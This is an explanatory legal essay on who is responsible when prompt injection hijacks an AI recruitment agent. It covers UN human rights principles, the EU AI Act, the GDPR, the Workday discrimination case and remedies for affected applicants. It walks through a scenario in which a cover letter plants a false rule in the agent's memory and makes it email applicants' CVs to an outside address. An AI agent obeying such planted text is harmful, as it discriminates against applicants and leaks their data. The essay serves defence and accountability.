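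The same test of knowledge applies to AI. A state is responsible for risks it knows or ought to know about, so it cannot plead ignorance of risks documented in scientific literature. Just Security is less confident that this test will work for agents, because state responsibility usually covers foreseeable harm and an agent's actions may be unpredictable. For prompt injection, OHCHR's position seems stronger. Nobody can predict which CV will hijack an agent, but researchers have described this kind of attack since 2022, and several governments have published warnings about it.

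OHCHR wants states to require human rights impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of systems in use, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. It also recommends a right to contest AI-assisted decisions and have a person review them. It says that states should not deploy a system, or should prohibit its use, if they cannot adequately reduce the risk. The report identifies policing, migration, welfare and military uses as the most sensitive, so a private employer's recruitment agent is not its main focus.

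OHCHR finds that existing ways to complain about AI are weak, because many are non-binding and companies can withhold information as trade secrets. But OHCHR's own recommendations are not binding either. García Salamanca points out that the report doesn't explain how anyone would enforce these duties against an unwilling state.

Principle 13 of OHCHR's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* distinguishes harm that a company causes or contributes to from harm that is "directly linked" to its operations, products or services through a business relationship. Under the Principles, a company should help remedy the first kind of harm, but not necessarily the second. The Principles do not discuss prompt injection, so the examples in this table are a matter of judgement.

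| The company's connection to the harm | Example | What the Principles expect |
|---|---|---|
| Causes it | The employer's agent automatically rejects people because of a hijacked ranking | Stop the harm and provide a remedy |
| Contributes to it | The agent's supplier knows that outsiders can plant notes in its memory, but gives employers no way to inspect them | Stop contributing, help provide a remedy and press others to act |
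| Is only linked to it | The model's developer warned against using the model this way, and the supplier ignored the warning | Use its influence over the supplier to prevent further harm |

The employer let an agent reject applicants based on the attacker's text, without a person checking the rejections. The attacker only wrote the text, so the employer would have a weak case if it objected that the attacker caused the harm.

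### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets binding rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The table lists the provisions most relevant to an attack on the recruitment agent.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | What a rejected applicant gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The system's developer | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against outsiders who try to alter its output | A safer system, but no direct claim |
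| 26 | The deployer | Human oversight, logs kept for at least six months, and notice to the people concerned | Knowledge that the employer uses an AI system |
| 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems | An assessment of the effect on fundamental rights before first use | Usually nothing, if the employer is an ordinary company |
| 73 | The developer, whom the deployer must alert | A report of any serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days | No notice of her own |
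| 86 | The deployer | An explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects someone, if that person asks | A starting point for a complaint |

Article 15 names data poisoning, the poisoning of ready-made models, and inputs designed to make a model err, but not prompt injection. Its requirement that systems be resilient against unauthorised attempts to exploit their weaknesses is broad enough to cover planted text. The required measures must suit the circumstances and risks, so a developer does not break the law merely because one attack succeeds.

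Article 27 would require a city council that hires through an agent to assess the effect on applicants' rights, but it would not require this of a private warehouse company. The company can still carry out the assessment voluntarily, and is expected to under the Guiding Principles.

A "serious incident" includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. An attack that made the agent discriminate against women would probably qualify. It is less clear whether an attack that only moved one cheating applicant above one honest applicant would qualify.

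None of this yet applies to the recruitment agent. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 requires incident reporting only for high-risk systems, so in practice that duty is probably postponed too. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have separate duties on cybersecurity and serious incidents, but these do not cover an employer's use of its agent.

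The delay gives developers time to prepare and allows technical standards to appear. It also means an applicant harmed in 2026 has to rely on older laws, mainly on data protection and discrimination.

### Data protection after an outside attack

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to a recruitment agent in the EU, and the UK has its own version. The GDPR's duties fall mainly on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A "processor" handles data on the controller's behalf.

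An employer might argue that it should not have to pay for a crime committed by a stranger. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered this argument in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023). In 2019 hackers broke into the Bulgarian tax agency's computers, and the personal data of more than six million people ended up on the internet. One of those people claimed 1,000 leva (about €510) in compensation from the agency. She did not allege that anyone had misused her data, but she feared that someone would, or that she would be blackmailed or even kidnapped.

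The court's answers were mixed for both sides:

- A successful hack does not by itself prove that the controller's security was inadequate. The GDPR requires protection suited to the risk, not perfect protection.
- The controller has to prove that its security was adequate. The national court must examine what the measures were and how well they worked in practice.
- The controller does not escape liability merely because an outsider committed the attack. It has to prove that it is in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.
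- Fear of misuse can be damage that deserves compensation, but the person has to show the damage and the national court must check that the fear is well founded.

The ruling concerned an ordinary hack, so it does not establish how a court would judge a case involving a hijacked agent. Under the same reasoning, the employer would probably have to explain what risks it identified and why it considered its precautions sufficient. It could argue that prompt injection has no complete solution, but that would be a weak defence if it had connected the agent to 8,000 old files the agent did not need. Its defence would be much stronger if it had restricted the agent's access, tested the agent and kept the results.

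**Breach notices.** Under the GDPR, a controller normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people concerned without undue delay. The definition of a breach covers the unlawful loss, destruction or alteration of data as well as leaks, so an attack that deletes job applications is a breach even if nobody outside the company sees them. It is arguable whether a distorted score counts as altered data, and a cautious employer would report it.

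Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision is allowed on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. An employer that approves an agent's scores without reading the applications may still be subject to this rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU court held that producing a score can be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on that score.

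**Who the controller is.** Several companies may supply parts of one agent, making it harder to tell who is responsible for what. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, examined this in its January 2026 report on agentic AI. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) quotes the report's central point: "AI agency does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility". Another firm, Burges Salmon, highlights the ICO's observation that agents have no legal personality. An employer therefore cannot name its agent as the party that decided to send out the CVs.

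The employer using the recruitment agent is a controller because it decides to rank applicants and chooses the agent to do it. A supplier that runs the software on the employer's instructions is probably a processor, with security duties of its own. If the supplier also uses the CVs to improve its products, it is likely a controller for that use. The ICO lists these divisions of responsibility as a risk and offers no formula that settles every case.

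The report identifies poisoned agent memory as a security threat and suggests that suppliers may have to build in strong controls because users cannot always be expected to govern an agent themselves. It is not formal guidance, as Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes. An employer's contract should state how quickly the supplier must report an attack and which logs it must hand over. Without such a clause, the employer could spend most of its 72 hours asking for records.

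### Discrimination law and Mobley v. Workday

An employer may be liable if planted documents cause its agent to turn away women, even though the employer did not intend to discriminate. Many legal systems prohibit indirect discrimination, called "disparate impact" in the United States, and do not require the claimant to prove intent.

An employer can normally defend a requirement by showing that the job needs it. It would struggle to do so if planted text made its agent require a certificate that far more men than women hold, because it never chose the requirement and does not believe in it. A claim based on one hijacked ranking would be harder to win, since a single decision may not count as a practice and provides few figures to compare. There seems to be no published judgment on a hijacked agent, so both points remain untested.

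The closest major case is a discrimination lawsuit that involves no attack. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025), Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through companies using Workday's screening software and received no offers. In July 2024 a federal court in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate impact claims to continue.

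Workday sells the software and did not employ any of these applicants, but the court accepted that it could legally be an "agent", someone who acts for another. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. The court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited people.

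In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of a larger group, whose members can choose to join. In January 2026, Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, a view two federal appeals courts have taken, according to HR Dive. The judge disagreed, and in July 2026 refused to let Workday appeal before the rest of the case is decided, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

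A ruling of 22 June 2026 matters more to suppliers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday must also face claims under California law. The judge held that Workday's liability as an agent would arise from its own conduct and would not depend on whether the employers it serves are liable. She also allowed a claim to proceed that the software may penalise signs of illness, such as medical leave. All of these rulings concern which claims can go ahead, and the court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

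Applicants in the United States can expect less help from the government than when the case began. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported Mobley earlier. In April 2025 President Trump ordered it to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. That September, the agency told staff to close all disparate-impact investigations. A delivery driver sued over the closure of her case, but the court found that she had no standing. Maatman and colleagues stress that disparate impact remains unlawful and that individuals can still sue employers. Few rejected applicants can afford a federal lawsuit, however, and the commentary on the Guiding Principles, published by the non-profit Shift, treats failure to enforce existing laws as a significant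 gap.

### The recruitment agent after an attack

The earlier example of the false certificate rule shows what a remedy involves. On 3 March a cover letter planted a note in the agent's memory, and by the time a recruiter found it on 20 May, it had influenced 20 rankings of about 40 people each. Suppose the logs also show that the same letter made the agent email the CVs of 11 other applicants, each naming two referees, to an outside address.

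The employer should first stop the agent from sending anything, make a restricted copy of its memory and logs, and suspend any automatic deletion of applications. It then has to tell people.

| Who | What happened to them | What the employer should tell them, and when |
|---|---|---|
| The data protection regulator | – | What it knows, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the leak, with further details later |
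| 11 applicants and their 22 referees | A stranger has their details | What leaked, the likely consequences and how to protect themselves, without undue delay if the risk is high |
| Applicants who lost an interview | The false rule kept them off a shortlist | What happened and what the employer offers, as soon as the reruns identify them |
| The other applicants in the 20 rankings | The agent judged them by a false rule, but the result was probably the same | A short explanation and a way to ask for a review |
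| The agent's supplier | Its product let the note in | The technical details, immediately, so that it can protect other customers |

The referees are easy to overlook because they never applied for anything. Any of the 33 people might be in hiding, so it makes sense to treat the risk as high for all of them.

The law is less clear about the roughly 800 people in the rankings. If the distorted scores are not a data breach, the GDPR places no general duty on the employer to disclose them. Under the Guiding Principles, the employer should still remedy the harm it caused, which it can hardly do without telling the people affected.

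Once the employer has rerun the 20 rankings with and without the false notes, it has to decide whom to help. It would be fairer to have a recruiter read the application of anyone whose chances clearly differed between the two sets of runs than to help only those who more likely than not lost an interview because of the notes. Suppose 20 applicants each reach the shortlist in 40% of runs without the notes and in none with them. About eight of the 20 lost an interview because of the notes, but the more-likely-than-not rule would help none of them, because each had less than an even chance of an interview without the notes. The recruiter should not see the agent's score, which could influence the new decision.

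If the post is still open, the employer can correct the decision by interviewing the displaced applicant. If someone has started the job, dismissing that person would usually harm somebody who did nothing wrong. The employer could instead offer the displaced applicant an interview for the next similar post and compensation for the lost chance. It should not accuse the author of the cover letter without further evidence, because the text may have come from a template or a CV-writing service.

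### What a rejected applicant can find out

An employer that discovers an attack can do all of this without waiting for a complaint. If the employer does not look for attacks, the applicant has to find the evidence. In the EU and the UK, she can ask for a copy of her personal data, and the employer normally has a month to respond. The table shows what she could expect in the case of the false certificate rule.

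| What she asks for | What she is likely to get |
|---|---|
| Her CV, her score and comments about her | A copy, unless the employer has deleted them |
| The note about certificates | Possibly nothing, because it does not mention her and may not be her personal data |
| The reasons for an automated decision | A meaningful explanation of how the system used her data |
| Other applicants' CVs | Usually nothing, because they have privacy rights too |
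| The employer's tests for bias | Usually nothing without a lawsuit, and perhaps nothing then |

The explanation is her best chance. In 2025 the EU court held in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria that a controller must explain the procedure and principles actually applied in an automated decision. An accurate explanation would have to mention the certificate rule, and she could reply that the advertisement did not ask for a certificate. But an employer that does not know about the note may send her its official selection criteria, believing that the agent followed them.

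EU discrimination law helps a rejected job applicant a little more. If she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. The EU Court of Justice held in Meister (2012) that an applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired instead, but that a refusal to disclose anything can count against the employer.

In the Workday case, the applicants asked for the company's bias-testing data. In May 2026 the court denied the request because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and the tests were done to help them give legal advice. The court also found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, although some of those customers had told the applicants to get it from Workday. However, it ordered Workday to hand over records about its own workforce, since the company uses the same tools on people who apply to work there.

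Maatman and colleagues advise employers to run bias tests under a lawyer's direction to keep the tests confidential. This may encourage companies to test at all, since they need not fear producing evidence for their opponents. But an employer could also compare its system's results for men and women while the system is under attack, find a 16-point gap and withhold this from the women affected. An employer that takes its human rights responsibilities seriously should at least publish a summary of its results.

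GCHRAGD's *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025), a statement on a UN expert group's report, describes complaint mechanisms for AI as opaque and calls for shifting the burden of proof to AI providers. C-340/21 already shifts the burden for the security of personal data in the EU. The Bulgarian taxpayers in that case heard about the hack from the media, but a shifted burden of proof does not help applicants who never learn of a concealed attack.

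Suppose 12 applicants missed out on an interview because of the false rule, and each has a 5% chance of complaining. The chance that none complains is 0.95¹², or about 54%. If one does, the employer may check the selection criteria, find nothing wrong and close the complaint. By the time anyone discovers the note, the employer may have deleted the logs, and the deadline for a discrimination claim, often only a few months, may have passed.

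The employer can reduce this problem by examining the agent's logs and memory whenever someone complains, even if the decision looks normal. It can also check some decisions that nobody has complained about. At one ranking per working day, the agent would have produced about 55 rankings between 3 March and 20 May. Suppose the false rule changed the shortlist in nine of them. If the employer picked 10 rankings at random and reran them without the agent's memory, there would be about an 86% chance that the 10 included at least one of the nine.
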